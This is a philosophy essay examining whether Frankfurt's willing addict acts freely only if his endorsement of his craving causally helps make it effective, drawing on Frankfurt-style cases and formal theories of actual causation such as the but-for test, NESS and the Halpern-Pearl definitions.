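# Does identifying with a desire require that the endorsement do causal work? Frankfurt's willing addict

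## The willing addict and the question he raises

The willing addict is an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson's anthology *Free Will*, 1982). The essay is about what separates persons from other creatures and what it takes for a person's will to be free. The addict cannot resist his craving for a drug, and he is delighted with his condition. He wants the craving to move him, and if it began to fade he would take steps to bring it back. Frankfurt held that this addict takes the drug freely, of his own free will, and may be morally responsible for taking it.

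The verdict is puzzling because the craving would have made him take the drug even if he had loathed it, so his approval seems to make no difference to what he does. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan writes that a contented smoker whose cravings would have made her smoke anyway is not smoking "particularly because of" her reflective desires. Greenspan takes this to explain why such a smoker lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense, though she may still be responsible for smoking. Frankfurt agreed that the addict's will is not free, but he also wrote that the craving moves the addict partly because the addict wants it to. If that is literally true, the addict's approval is one of the causes of what he does. Otherwise, either the verdict rests on something other than causation or it is wrong.

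The example builds on the old idea that people act freely when they do what they want. Course notes from Pomona College describe an obvious problem with this idea. A smoker who wishes she did not want to smoke still does what she wants when she lights a cigarette, yet it seems odd to call her free. Frankfurt responded by considering what people want to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies his account as a mesh theory, on which free action depends on a fit between the desire that moves a person and other parts of her psychology.

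### Wanting, and wanting to want

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, such as take a drug. Frankfurt used "want" so broadly that a person can have a first-order desire without feeling anything, without knowing about it, or while sincerely believing that he wants the opposite. Most of these desires never lead to action. Frankfurt called the one that moves a person to act, or would move him if he acted, the person's will. A will in this sense differs from an intention. Someone may have a settled intention to work but go to the pub anyway because his desire to go there is stronger, and that desire is then his will.

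A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats narcotics addicts with psychotherapy and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to crave the drug. He does not want to take it, and he may prudently make sure that he could not satisfy the craving if it came. He does not yet crave the drug, so giving it to him today might satisfy none of his desires. He wants to feel some pull from the craving without acting on it.

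Suppose instead that a man wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. He has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be his will. He must already want to concentrate, at least a little, or his volition would have no desire to favour. (Frankfurt noted a possible exception, a person who admires someone so much that he wants to share that person's will without knowing what it is.) But his desire to concentrate may not prevail over his other desires. Second-order volitions need not be wise or moral, and Frankfurt allowed that a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought.

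Later writers often use the looser word "endorsement" for any attitude in favour of being moved by a given desire. Frankfurt's first version of this attitude was the second-order volition. He thought that a person identifies with a desire by forming a second-order volition in its favour, and that this makes the desire more truly his own and any desire he rejects more like something that merely happens in him.

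### Three addicts

Frankfurt's essay compares the willing addict with two other addicts. All three have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving, and differ only in their attitudes to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, always without success. The wanton addict can reason perfectly well about how to obtain the drug, but he has no view about which of his desires should move him, and never considers whether he should be the sort of man this craving moves.

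To describe how the three differ, Frankfurt distinguished acting freely from having freedom of the will. Acting freely means doing something of one's own free will, and he thought this was enough freedom for moral responsibility. Freedom of the will means being free to have whichever will one wants. A person can have the will he wants but lack freedom of the will if no other will is open to him.

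| Addict | What he wants | What he wants to want | What moves him | Does he act freely? | Does he have freedom of the will? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | To take the drug, and also to refrain | He wants the desire to refrain to be his will | The craving | No: the craving moves him against his will | No |
| Wanton | To take the drug, and perhaps also to refrain | He has no second-order volition | The craving | The 1971 essay gives no verdict | No: he lacks it "by default" |
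| Willing | To take the drug; the essay mentions no contrary desire | He wants the craving to be his will | The craving, which is effective partly because he wants it to be, according to Frankfurt | Yes | No |

Commentators fill the gap in the wanton's row in opposite ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Frankfurt the rule that people act of their own free will if and only if the will behind the action is the one they want. The wanton wants no particular will, so he does not act freely. Greenspan considers a thinner reading, on which acting freely is just acting on whatever desire is one's will, so both the wanton and Greenspan's cat would act freely. Frankfurt's wording supports neither reading outright, because he described circumstances that are sufficient for acting freely but did not say they were necessary.

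The two remaining addicts make a cleaner comparison because they share a craving, take the same drug, and could not have done otherwise. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that neither has control over his action, so a theory that ties responsibility to control gives no basis for distinguishing them. They differ in whether the action expresses the self. This difference makes the pair useful for distinguishing theories of responsibility, but it does not explain how the willing addict's action comes to express him. An action might express a person's attitude because the attitude helped to produce it, or only in the weaker sense that it fits the attitude, as a song written by someone else can express a person's mood.

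### Causing a craving and making it one's own

An endorsement might affect whether a desire, such as the addict's craving, exists, whether it prevails over competing desires, or whether the person acts on it. For example, the man who wants the desire to concentrate to be his will could stir up that desire by reading about people he admires. If he already has the desire, his endorsement could make it prevail over the desire to look at his phone. Once he has sat down to work, his endorsement could keep him looking for a pen when he would otherwise have given up.

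The willing addict's craving comes from his addiction, though he would try to renew it if it faded. The craving prevails over his other desires without help, but whether he takes the drug also depends on other things, such as whether he can find a dealer. If he kept a good supply at home because he likes being an addict, his endorsement would be a real cause of tonight's drug-taking. It would be the wrong kind of cause for Frankfurt, though, because his claim was about why the craving is effective. The wanton might also keep a supply at home, simply because he expects to want it.

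The addiction could also cause the endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a hypothetical case in which the drug itself makes the addict willing, by impairing his judgement about his own desires. His craving and his endorsement would then agree because the drug had produced both, so their agreement would be no evidence that the endorsement had moved him at all.

All of these are causal roles. An endorsement might instead have a constitutive role, making the craving count as the addict's own whether or not it makes anything happen. Consent can work this way. Suppose a man walks through an open front door, as he was going to do regardless. He is a guest if the owner is happy to have him there and has told him so, and an intruder otherwise. The owner's consent determines his status even though it didn't cause him to enter.

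Frankfurt's treatment of the unwilling addict is some evidence that endorsing a desire can make it one's own without making it effective. The addict identifies with his desire to refrain, and Frankfurt wrote that in doing so he makes it "more truly his own", yet he always takes the drug anyway. This doesn't settle the willing addict's case, since acting freely on a desire may require more than owning it. Endorsing a desire might be enough to make it one's own, while acting on it freely might also require that the endorsement helped cause the action.

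Gorman, in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, shows how small the causal role of endorsement can be. Gorman asks when an action is attributable to someone, meaning that it comes from her own agency and she is in principle open to moral responsibility for it. Some theories require an actual act of endorsement, which makes the resulting action hers. Gorman thinks people rarely perform such acts but are still responsible for what they do. On Gorman's account, it is enough that the person would, on reflection, approve to some degree of acting on the desire that moves her, for some purpose other than getting rid of that desire.

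A hypothetical approval never took place, so it cannot have caused anything. Gorman still does not count cases where the action matches the agent's approval only by luck. Suppose that the mental states leading to an action also make the agent hit her head, and that the blow leaves her disposed to approve of the action. Gorman rules this out by requiring that the states that produce the action, together with the rest of her psychology, reliably make it one she would approve of. This account still connects approval to action, but through the states that produce the action rather than through any effect of the approval.

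### Switches, bills, bicycles and trains

Even if the addict does endorse his craving, the endorsement can be related to the craving in several ways. The most generous to Frankfurt is overdetermination, where two causes both operate and either would have been enough alone. In a footnote about shared responsibility, Frankfurt describes two people who, unaware of each other, flick two switches at the same moment. Either switch alone would have turned on the light. If the willing addict is like this, his addiction and his endorsement both make the craving effective. But a second-order volition needs a craving to favour, so the endorsement cannot replace the craving in the way that one switch can replace another. For the comparison to hold, the endorsement would have to be strong enough to make even a weak craving effective.

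In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and another that would have produced it plays no part. Suppose two friends both hold out their cards to pay for dinner, and the waiter takes one. The other card would have covered the bill, but it isn't used. The willing addict's craving might preempt his endorsement in the same way. The roles can also be reversed. Greenspan recounts a case from Frankfurt's later work in which a man takes a drug simply because he wants its effects, unaware that he has become addicted to it. Here the addiction is the unused cause, which would have made him take the drug if he had not decided to.

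A standby endorsement has no effect now but would have one if the desire weakened. A father jogging beside his daughter's bicycle with his hands off the saddle is on standby, because he is not holding her up but would catch her if she wobbled. This differs only slightly from preemption. The second friend had already produced a card, whereas the father has nothing to do until something goes wrong. The willing addict's endorsement is at least on standby, since Frankfurt stipulated that the addict would try to restore a fading craving. But that stipulation does not show whether his endorsement contributes anything while the craving is strong.

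An inert endorsement makes no difference now and would make none if the desire weakened. A passenger may be very pleased that her train is going to Edinburgh, but her pleasure does not drive the train and would not restart it if it stopped. To get an inert version of the willing addict, suppose that his approval adds nothing to the craving and that no step open to him could revive it. (If he had such a step and shrugged it off, one might doubt that he wanted the craving to move him in the first place.)

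A bystander could not tell these addicts apart, but a theory of free action can classify them differently. If an endorsement must help make the desire effective, the overdetermined addict acts freely, but the addicts whose endorsements are inert or only on standby do not. If the endorsement need only be ready to intervene, the standby addict would count as acting freely. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, develops a related idea about control over behaviour in general, not free action in particular. Baril requires a disposition to endorse rather than an actual endorsement, and denies that control is a matter of causation.

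The most permissive view requires only that the desire fit the endorsement. The Pomona College notes explain acting freely in this way, as acting from a first-order desire that conforms with one's second-order volitions. An inert endorsement passes that test, because a craving can conform to an attitude that has no influence on it. Frankfurt's own formulation was more demanding. It required that the will that moved the person be his will "because it was the will he wanted". On an ordinary causal reading of "because", an addict whose endorsement is inert does not meet this requirement.

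## What Frankfurt wrote in 1969 and 1971

The word "because" was already important to Frankfurt two years before he introduced the willing addict. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. His idea was that something might make an action unavoidable without playing any part in producing it. The principle looks safe because the things that usually leave someone no alternative, such as coercion, hypnosis or an inner compulsion, also make him act as he does.

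His examples begin with a man named Jones, who decides to do something for reasons of his own. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. Frankfurt thought that whether Jones is responsible depends on what led him to act. In one version, the threat frightens Jones so much that he forgets his decision and acts from terror alone. He may be responsible for making the decision but not for the action, because the decision "played no role" in bringing it about. In another version, Jones takes the threat seriously, and it would have made him act if he had not already decided to, but he acts on his earlier decision. He is then as responsible as he would have been without the threat.

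Frankfurt also mentioned that Jones might act on two motives at once, each sufficient for what he does. He set this possibility aside to keep the case clear, though it is the closest to his later account of the willing addict.

### The intervener who never acts

A critic could object that a threatened man does have an alternative, since he can refuse and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man named Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep that hidden. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide on something else, he will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of the brain to make Jones decide and act as Black wants. Black might be able to predict the decision because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. But Jones decides on his own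 to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thought it would be quite unreasonable to excuse him. If Black had not been there, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons. Black's readiness to intervene does not help explain what Jones did, so Frankfurt gave it no weight in judging Jones.

Philosophers still argue about this case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) covers the main objections. Some critics say Jones did have an alternative, because he could have failed to make the decision on his own. Frankfurt's allies answer that Jones would then have been merely Black's puppet, and they doubt that the chance of becoming one could be what makes him responsible.

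A harder objection concerns the sign that Black relies on. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something has already determined his decision, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones could still decide the other way after Black has stood down. The philosopher Derk Pereboom answers with the case of Joe, who is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction and could change his mind only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. A device in Joe's brain would make him choose to evade the tax if such a reason occurred. Joe cheats without any such reason occurring to him, though one could have at any moment. He seems responsible, although he could not have decided to pay. Critics have challenged this case too.

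Frankfurt's verdict on the willing addict depends on some answer of this kind. If responsibility requires alternatives, the addict's craving excuses him whatever his endorsement does, because it leaves him no alternatives.

### Acting only because one has to

Frankfurt wanted to keep excuses such as "I had to do it". He considered a principle that would excuse anyone who acted because he could not have done otherwise, but thought it too generous. When we accept such an excuse, we take the person to mean that his reason for acting was not that he really wanted to. Frankfurt therefore settled on a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

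The word "only" leaves room for someone who acts partly because he has no choice and partly because he really wants to. Frankfurt thought that such a person may well be responsible. But the essay adds at the end that really wanting to do the thing is not enough to make someone responsible. Suppose that a clerk who has long wanted to see his employer ruined empties the employer's safe at gunpoint. If he acted only because of the gun, he has an excuse despite his wish.

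This seems to imply that the willing addict's approval must help to produce what he does, but the argument has a gap. The clerk wants his employer to lose the money, but he does not want to be moved by fear of a gun. Similarly, the stampeded Jones had decided on the action but not on being terrified into it. The willing addict, however, approves of the desire that moves him. The 1969 essay does not discuss this kind of attitude, so someone could accept its closing principle and still hold that endorsing one's motive matters in a way that wanting the outcome does not. Frankfurt could have said this about the addict in 1971, but he said instead that the endorsement was a second cause.

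### The argument about the willing addict

Frankfurt (1971) uses the addict as an illustration near the end of *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He had just described a person who does what he wants, does it because he wants to, and has the will that moves him because he wants that will. Such a person acts freely. Frankfurt added that he cannot complain that his will was imposed on him, or that he was only "a passive bystander" while it took shape. That would not follow if his will merely had to match his wishes, because a bystander can also be pleased with what he sees.

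Frankfurt defined a person's will as the desire that moves him to act, but "his will" could also mean a will that is truly his own. The addict's endorsement could then make the will his even if it has no effect, so its role would be only constitutive. Frankfurt's remark that the willing addict "has made this will his own" fits this reading. But he wrote in the preceding sentence that the craving is the addict's "effective desire also because he wants it to be". That sentence is about why the craving moves the addict, and is hard to read as a claim about ownership.

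The passage as a whole makes the following argument:

1. The craving would be effective whether or not the addict wanted it to be, so his will is not free.
2. When he takes the drug, he nevertheless takes it freely and of his own free will.
3. The craving is effective because he is addicted.
4. The craving is also effective because he wants it to be.
5. His will is outside his control, but by wanting the craving to be effective he has made this will his own.
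6. The craving is therefore effective "not only because of his addiction", and he may be morally responsible for taking the drug.

Frankfurt described steps 3 and 4 together as overdetermination. The last step resembles his 1969 principle, under which a person had an excuse if his lack of alternatives was the whole explanation of what he did. Similarly, the addict may lack an excuse because his addiction is not the whole explanation of why his craving moves him. In 1971, however, Frankfurt asked why a particular desire is effective rather than why someone acts. He also replaced the loose phrase "what he really wanted to do" with the more definite notion of a second-order volition.

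Greenspan points out that Frankfurt dropped any explicit reference to his narrower principle in the second essay. Just before introducing the addict, he cited the first essay in a footnote, but only for its claim that responsibility does not require alternatives. Reading the addict passage as an echo of the narrower principle is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one, because without something like that principle it is unclear why it should matter that the addiction is not the *only* cause.

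The table compares the addict with three of the men from 1969.

| Case | What left him no alternative | Did it produce the action? | Did his own decision or endorsement help to produce it? | Frankfurt's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, stampeded by the threat | The threat | Yes | No | Not responsible for the action |
| Jones, threatened but acting on his own decision | The threat, if no reasonable man could defy it | No | Yes | Responsible |
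| Jones, watched by Black | Black's readiness to step in | No | Yes | Responsible |
| Willing addict | The addiction | Yes | Yes, according to Frankfurt | May be responsible |

If Frankfurt is wrong about the willing addict's endorsement, the addict's entries in the two middle columns are the same as those of the stampeded Jones. Step 5 does not help, because a person can make a desire his own without making it effective, as the unwilling addict does. The argument therefore depends on step 4.

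Frankfurt hedged in two places. He wrote "I am inclined" to understand the case as overdetermination, and he concluded that the addict "may be" morally responsible. The second hedge probably means little, since acting freely is only one condition of responsibility, and he also wrote "may well be" in the 1969 essay about people who act partly because they want to. The first is more interesting because it qualifies only the causal account. Frankfurt stated flatly that the addict takes the drug freely, then offered overdetermination as his preferred way of understanding how, so he may have been surer that the addict acts freely than he was of the explanation.

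### Is the endorsement really a second cause?

Frankfurt asserted that the craving is effective partly because the addict wants it to be, but he gave no argument for this claim. The nearest thing to evidence is the addict's readiness to restore a fading craving, but that shows only that his endorsement would act if the craving weakened. Black was also ready to intervene if Jones was about to decide against what Black wanted, and Frankfurt insisted that Black's readiness had no part in what Jones did. By the same reasoning, the addict's readiness to revive a weak craving has no part in making a strong one effective.

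A better defence would start from what second-order volitions are. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, reads the 1971 essay as treating desires of both orders as states that motivate people, differing only in what they are desires for. On this reading, a second-order volition to act out of loyalty moves a person to bring it about that he does so. The willing addict's endorsement would likewise push him towards being moved by his craving.

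Even if the willing addict's endorsement pushes him toward taking the drug, it may not contribute anything to his taking it. The unwilling addict's volition also pushes, and it never succeeds. The willing addict's endorsement favors the same action as his craving, so there may be nothing left for it to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism gives him a conflicting desire about taking the drug, which Frankfurt's text does not mention. His endorsement could then help overcome that desire, but an irresistible craving would overcome it without help.

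Frankfurt's footnote about the two light switches imagines that someone else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. Frankfurt thought that both of them might then be fully, though not solely, responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light's going on. Treating the addiction as one switch and the endorsement as the other would not fill the gap, because Frankfurt stipulated that both people flick their switches. A third person who merely stood in the doorway hoping for light would not be responsible for it, and the footnote gives no reason to compare the addict's endorsement to a flicked switch rather than to this person's hope.

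It is also puzzling how the addict's will could be outside his control and still be his will because he wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a helpful example from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Sally is driving a car with dual controls and steers it to the right. Her instructor is happy with this, but he would have made the car go right if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. Sally therefore cannot change whether the car goes right, yet it goes right because she steers it that way.

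The willing addict differs from Sally because his addiction is already at work, while her instructor does nothing. Suppose instead that Sally and the instructor both turn the wheel, each hard enough to turn the car alone. She still cannot prevent the car from going right, but her steering is plausibly one of the things that turn it. Frankfurt's two claims about the addict are therefore consistent, because a person can lack control over an outcome, in the sense that he could not have prevented it, and still help to produce it. But we know that Sally is steering, and we don't know in the same way that the addict's endorsement helps to move him.

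Even if the endorsement does contribute, the addict might be responsible for less than Frankfurt supposed. John Locke described a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The encyclopedia entry suggests that we could blame him for deciding to stay, since he could have protested or tried the door, but not for staying. One might likewise hold the addict responsible for endorsing his craving but not for taking the drug. Frankfurt made a similar distinction when he held the stampeded Jones responsible for his decision but not for his action.

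### Coincidence and "happy chance"

Some readers have described the willing addict as though his endorsement were not a cause. Scanlon holds that the addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will because it is "only a coincidence" that he acts from a desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt's essay gives this reading some support. Frankfurt wrote that people exercise freedom of the will when they bring their will into agreement with their second-order volitions, and that someone without this freedom may feel its lack on realising that the agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The willing addict seems to fit this description, because he has the will he wants but his will is not free.

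But Frankfurt's reason for denying that the addict's will is free was that the craving would be effective whatever he wanted. That does not make the agreement between his will and his wishes a coincidence. Sally's car would have gone right whatever she wanted, but it was no coincidence that it went where she steered it. Scanlon's description also conflicts with step 4, since a craving that is effective partly because the addict wants it to be does not match his wishes by chance.

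Scanlon's word "coincidence" fits best if the addict's endorsement is inert. It is not quite right if the endorsement is only on standby. A thermostat might be set to 20 degrees on a day when the sun keeps the room at exactly that temperature. The heating is off, so the thermostat does not explain why the room is warm now, but the match is not pure luck, because the heating would come on if the room cooled. The standby addict would likewise try to restore the agreement between his will and his wishes if it broke down.

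The "happy chance" remark raises a difficulty for Frankfurt. If the addict's endorsement helps make his craving effective, then he helps secure the agreement between his will and his volition. By that remark's standard, he is exercising freedom of the will, which Frankfurt says he lacks. The essay seems to contain two ideas of this freedom. One is that a person brings about the agreement himself, and the other is that he could have had a different will if he had wanted it. An addict whose endorsement does causal work meets the first standard but not the second. Frankfurt relied on the second when he judged the addict, and he can keep step 4 if he qualifies the earlier remark. Giving up step 4, as Scanlon's reading in effect does, would damage his position more, because his conclusion about responsibility depends on it. Scanlon's description is therefore doubtful as an account of what Frankfurt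 meant in 1971, though it may well be true of many people who are content with their addictions.

Greenspan treats the causal question as one about what would have happened otherwise. She asks whether the willing addict smoked because of her endorsement or would have smoked anyway because of her addiction. Both can be true. The Jones who was threatened but acted on his own decision would have done the same thing anyway, and he still did it because of his decision. Greenspan writes that the contented smoker does not smoke "particularly because of" her reflective desires. Frankfurt could agree if this means that those desires made no difference to whether she smoked, but not if it means that they were not among the causes.

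Greenspan can still hold the smoker responsible on other grounds, namely that she smokes voluntarily and has a general capacity to control her behaviour by reflecting on it. On this view, even someone who had never considered whether she wanted to be a smoker could be responsible for smoking. Greenspan can therefore agree with Frankfurt that the willing addict is responsible without requiring his endorsement to cause anything, but on her account identifying with his addiction does not seem to change how responsible he is.

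## The addict as a causal model

A contented smoker who would have smoked anyway may still be smoking partly because she wants to be a smoker. This depends on when something counts as a cause of an effect that would have happened without it. In 1971 Frankfurt called the willing addict's case overdetermination but did not say what overdetermination requires. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have since produced definitions of causation exact enough to apply to the addict.

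The usual method is to list the variables that matter and write an equation for each one that depends on the others. As Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains, the equations describe what would happen if someone intervened and changed one of the variables. Three variables are enough to begin with:

- A is 1 if the man is addicted, and 0 if he is not.
- E is 1 if he endorses his craving, and 0 if he does not.
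- C is 1 if the craving is effective, and 0 if it is not.

The man can endorse a desire for the drug only if he has one, so we assume for now that without the addiction he would still have a mild taste for it, too weak to move him by itself.

### Four addicts, two patterns of outcome

If the endorsement is inert, the craving is effective exactly when the man is addicted, so C = A. In a case of overdetermination, either the addiction or the endorsement is enough, so C = A or E. The same equation gives the right outcomes for preemption and standby, because in both the addiction makes the craving effective when the man is addicted, and the endorsement does so when he is not.

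| Addicted? | Endorses the craving? | Inert | Overdetermined | Preempted | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effective | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| Yes | No | Effective | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| No | Yes | Not effective | Effective | Effective | Effective |
| No | No | Not effective | Not effective | Not effective | Not effective |

The last three columns are identical, so removing the man's addiction, his endorsement or both would not show whether his endorsement had been helping to cause his drug-taking or would have caused it only if the addiction had not. The same limit applies to tests that remove an endorsement from a person or an AI system and observe what they do.

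Halpern discusses a well-known example of this problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The rule that the bottle shatters if either of them throws doesn't distinguish this case from one in which both rocks hit it together, so Halpern adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle.

The addict needs a similar variable. Let P be 1 if his endorsement actually strengthens his craving, and 0 if it does not. To represent preemption, let T be 1 if the endorsement has begun to act, and 0 if it has not. For example, the addict might start reminding himself how much he enjoys the drug, but the craving moves him before this has any effect. The standby addict would start only if his craving were weak.

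| Endorsement | Equations | Value of P when he is addicted and endorses the craving |
|---|---|---|
| Inert | P = 0; C = A | 0 |
| Overdetermined | P = E; C = A or P | 1 |
| Preempted | T = E; P = T and not A; C = A or P | 0 |
| Standby | P = E and not A; C = A or P | 0 |

The overdetermined and standby addicts differ only in the equation for P, and the two equations give different values only when the man is both addicted and willing, as Frankfurt's addict is. Frankfurt's claim that the craving is effective partly because the addict wants it to be therefore requires P to be 1, and no list of what the addict would do under other conditions can establish that P is 1.

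### Three tests of causation

Courts often use the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The willing addict's endorsement fails this test in all four structures, since his craving would have been effective anyway. But the addiction also fails it in every structure except the inert one. In the standby case, the addiction alone makes the craving effective, but the endorsement would have done so if the addiction had been absent. The addiction is therefore not a cause under the but-for test, which shows that the test is too strict. "He would have done it anyway" is thus a poor reason to deny that the endorsement is a cause.

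The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker requirement in 1959, which Richard Wright later developed under the name NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) describe a cause as a condition that some set of actual conditions needs in order to be sufficient for the effect. The philosopher J. L. Mackie's similar INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

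The overdetermined addict's endorsement passes the test. A set that contains the endorsement and his mild taste for the drug, but not the addiction, is sufficient to make the craving effective, and it would not be sufficient without the endorsement. The addiction passes in the same way, as part of a different set. An inert endorsement fails because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient.

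A standby endorsement is a harder case because it also guarantees that the craving will be effective. If the addiction did not make the craving effective, the endorsement would. The endorsement might therefore seem sufficient for the craving's effectiveness, and so a cause of it. Halpern raises this problem with the case of Pamela, who drinks tea that Claire has poisoned. David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. Claire's poisoning the tea and Pamela's drinking it still seem sufficient for Pamela's death, but the poison did not kill her.

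Wright and Puppe answer that a set of conditions can guarantee an outcome without being causally sufficient for it. To be causally sufficient, every condition in the relevant causal law must actually hold, and the process by which the poison would have killed was never completed. The standby addict's endorsement fails for the same reason, because it never strengthened his craving. This seems right, but the test now depends on knowing which process ran to completion, and P was added to supply that information.

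Another definition, which Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in its 2005 form in *Causes and Explanations*, lets us apply the but-for test while imagining that other things had been different. To see whether the endorsement is a cause, we may imagine that the man is not addicted. The craving must then be ineffective without the endorsement and effective with it, even if we return any of the intermediate steps to their actual values.

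The overdetermined addict's endorsement meets both requirements. An inert endorsement fails because, without the addiction, the craving is ineffective whether or not the man endorses it. The standby addict's endorsement would take effect if he were not addicted. But in fact it did not take effect, so P was 0. If we hold P at 0 while removing the addiction, the craving is not effective, so the endorsement is not a cause.

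Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed a stricter rule, under which we may hold other variables at their actual values during the but-for test but no longer change them. The overdetermined addict really is addicted, so removing his endorsement alone makes no difference. Removing his addiction alone makes none either, but removing both does. Under this rule, the pair is therefore the cause, and the endorsement is only part of it.

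| Endorsement | But-for test | Necessary element of a sufficient set | Halpern–Pearl, 2005 | Halpern, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Overdetermined | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Preempted | Not a cause | Not a cause, if the process must be complete | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Standby | Not a cause | Not a cause, if the process must be complete | Not a cause | Not a cause |

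The difference between a cause and part of a cause probably matters little for Frankfurt, who needed to claim only that the addiction was not the whole explanation. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the 2015 version, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) treats the two terms as equivalent when comparing the definitions.

Adding detail to a model can also turn part of a cause into a full cause. In Halpern's example of a forest fire, lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it. If the model includes separate variables for a fire from lightning alone, from the match alone and from both, the lightning and the match each become a full cause under the 2015 definition. Halpern defends this result by arguing that someone who includes those variables cares how the fire came about. Frankfurt also cared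 how the craving came to be effective.

A critic could doubt our judgements about these cases. The philosopher David Lewis set aside cases with two sufficient causes because we "lack firm naïve opinions about them". Wright and Puppe object that almost everyone does have an opinion and treats both as causes. They seem right about two fires that meet and burn down a house. Opinions about an endorsement and a craving may well be less firm, since nobody can observe the two combining.

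Even when the definitions agree, they can give the wrong answer if the model is bad. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee after an assassin has decided not to poison it. The person survives if there is no poison *or* there is an antidote, which has the same form as C = A or E. The 2005 definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, though most people would deny this. The model omits the fact that the antidote had nothing to neutralise. If we add a variable for whether it neutralises any poison, the case takes the standby form and the antidote is no longer a cause. Similarly, writing C = A or E for the willing addict and concluding that his endorsement is a cause would assume what Frankfurt needed to show.

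### An endorsement that helps but is not enough

So far, the endorsement has either been strong enough to make the craving effective or done nothing while the addiction was present. It could also make a real but small contribution. Imagine that a craving is effective if its strength is at least 10, and that the addiction supplies 12 units. (Nobody knows how to measure cravings in such units, but they keep the arithmetic simple.)

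If the endorsement supplies 11 units, the total is 23. Either source alone would bring the craving to 10, so the case is overdetermined. If the endorsement supplies only 5, the total is 17. The endorsement then makes the craving stronger, but it is neither necessary, since the addiction's 12 units are enough, nor sufficient, since 5 is less than 10.

The endorsement of 5 units fails the but-for test for being a cause of the craving's effectiveness. It also seems to fail the NESS test, because any set that includes all 12 units from the addiction is already sufficient. Wright thinks we should describe the addiction's contribution more loosely, as *at least 5* units, which is also true. That fact is sufficient together with the endorsement's 5 units, but not alone. The endorsement would then be a necessary element of a sufficient set.

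In Wright's own example, one person casts twice as many votes as another, and the larger block is just enough to pass a measure. Wright argues that who supplied which votes cannot matter to causation. Puppe objects to dividing up an actual contribution in this way, and holds that a contribution that is insufficient by itself is not a cause when another is sufficient by itself.

Under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, whether the endorsement is a cause depends on which strengths the addiction could have had. Halpern takes a similar example from Wright, in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The smaller discharge is not a cause if the larger could only have been 15 or 0, but it is a cause if the larger could also have been 4, since 4 and 13 together exceed 14. Halpern suggests that the choice between these models should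 depend on whether the first defendant had an on-off switch or could control the amount.

If the addiction's strength is set to 7 units, the craving is too weak to be effective without the endorsement, but it reaches 12 units and is effective with it. So the endorsement is a cause if the addiction can have intermediate strengths, but not if its strength must be 12 or 0. Under the 2015 definition, however, the endorsement is not even part of a cause, because we may not change the addiction's strength while testing the endorsement, and removing the addiction alone is enough to make the craving ineffective.

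It is hard to say whether a causal model should represent an addiction as simply present or absent, or as having degrees of strength. Addictions do vary in strength, which favours degrees. But the addict cannot weaken his addiction tonight, so Halpern's suggestion about the options open to a person does not clearly favour them. Wright's argument about votes is fairly persuasive if the two contributions are of the same kind and add together, but Frankfurt did not make that assumption about psychology.

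Describing the effect more precisely does not avoid the dispute. Without the endorsement, the craving would have had a strength of 12 rather than 17, so the endorsement is a but-for cause of its having a strength of exactly 17. But Frankfurt's claim was about why the craving was effective, and a strength of 12 would also have made it effective. Wright and Puppe credit the German jurist Karl Engisch with showing in 1931 that adding detail to the result in this way is circular, because we choose the details to get the causal answer we already want.

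Frankfurt's term "overdetermination" also does not settle whether the endorsement is a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to a theory of causation, as any case where the theory recognises a cause that fails the but-for test. An endorsement of 5 units therefore gives us overdetermination on Wright's theory but not on Puppe's. But this definition is too broad to help Frankfurt by itself, because it also covers the standby addict, where the cause that fails the but-for test is the addiction rather than the endorsement. The term supports his conclusion only if we already know that the endorsement is a cause.

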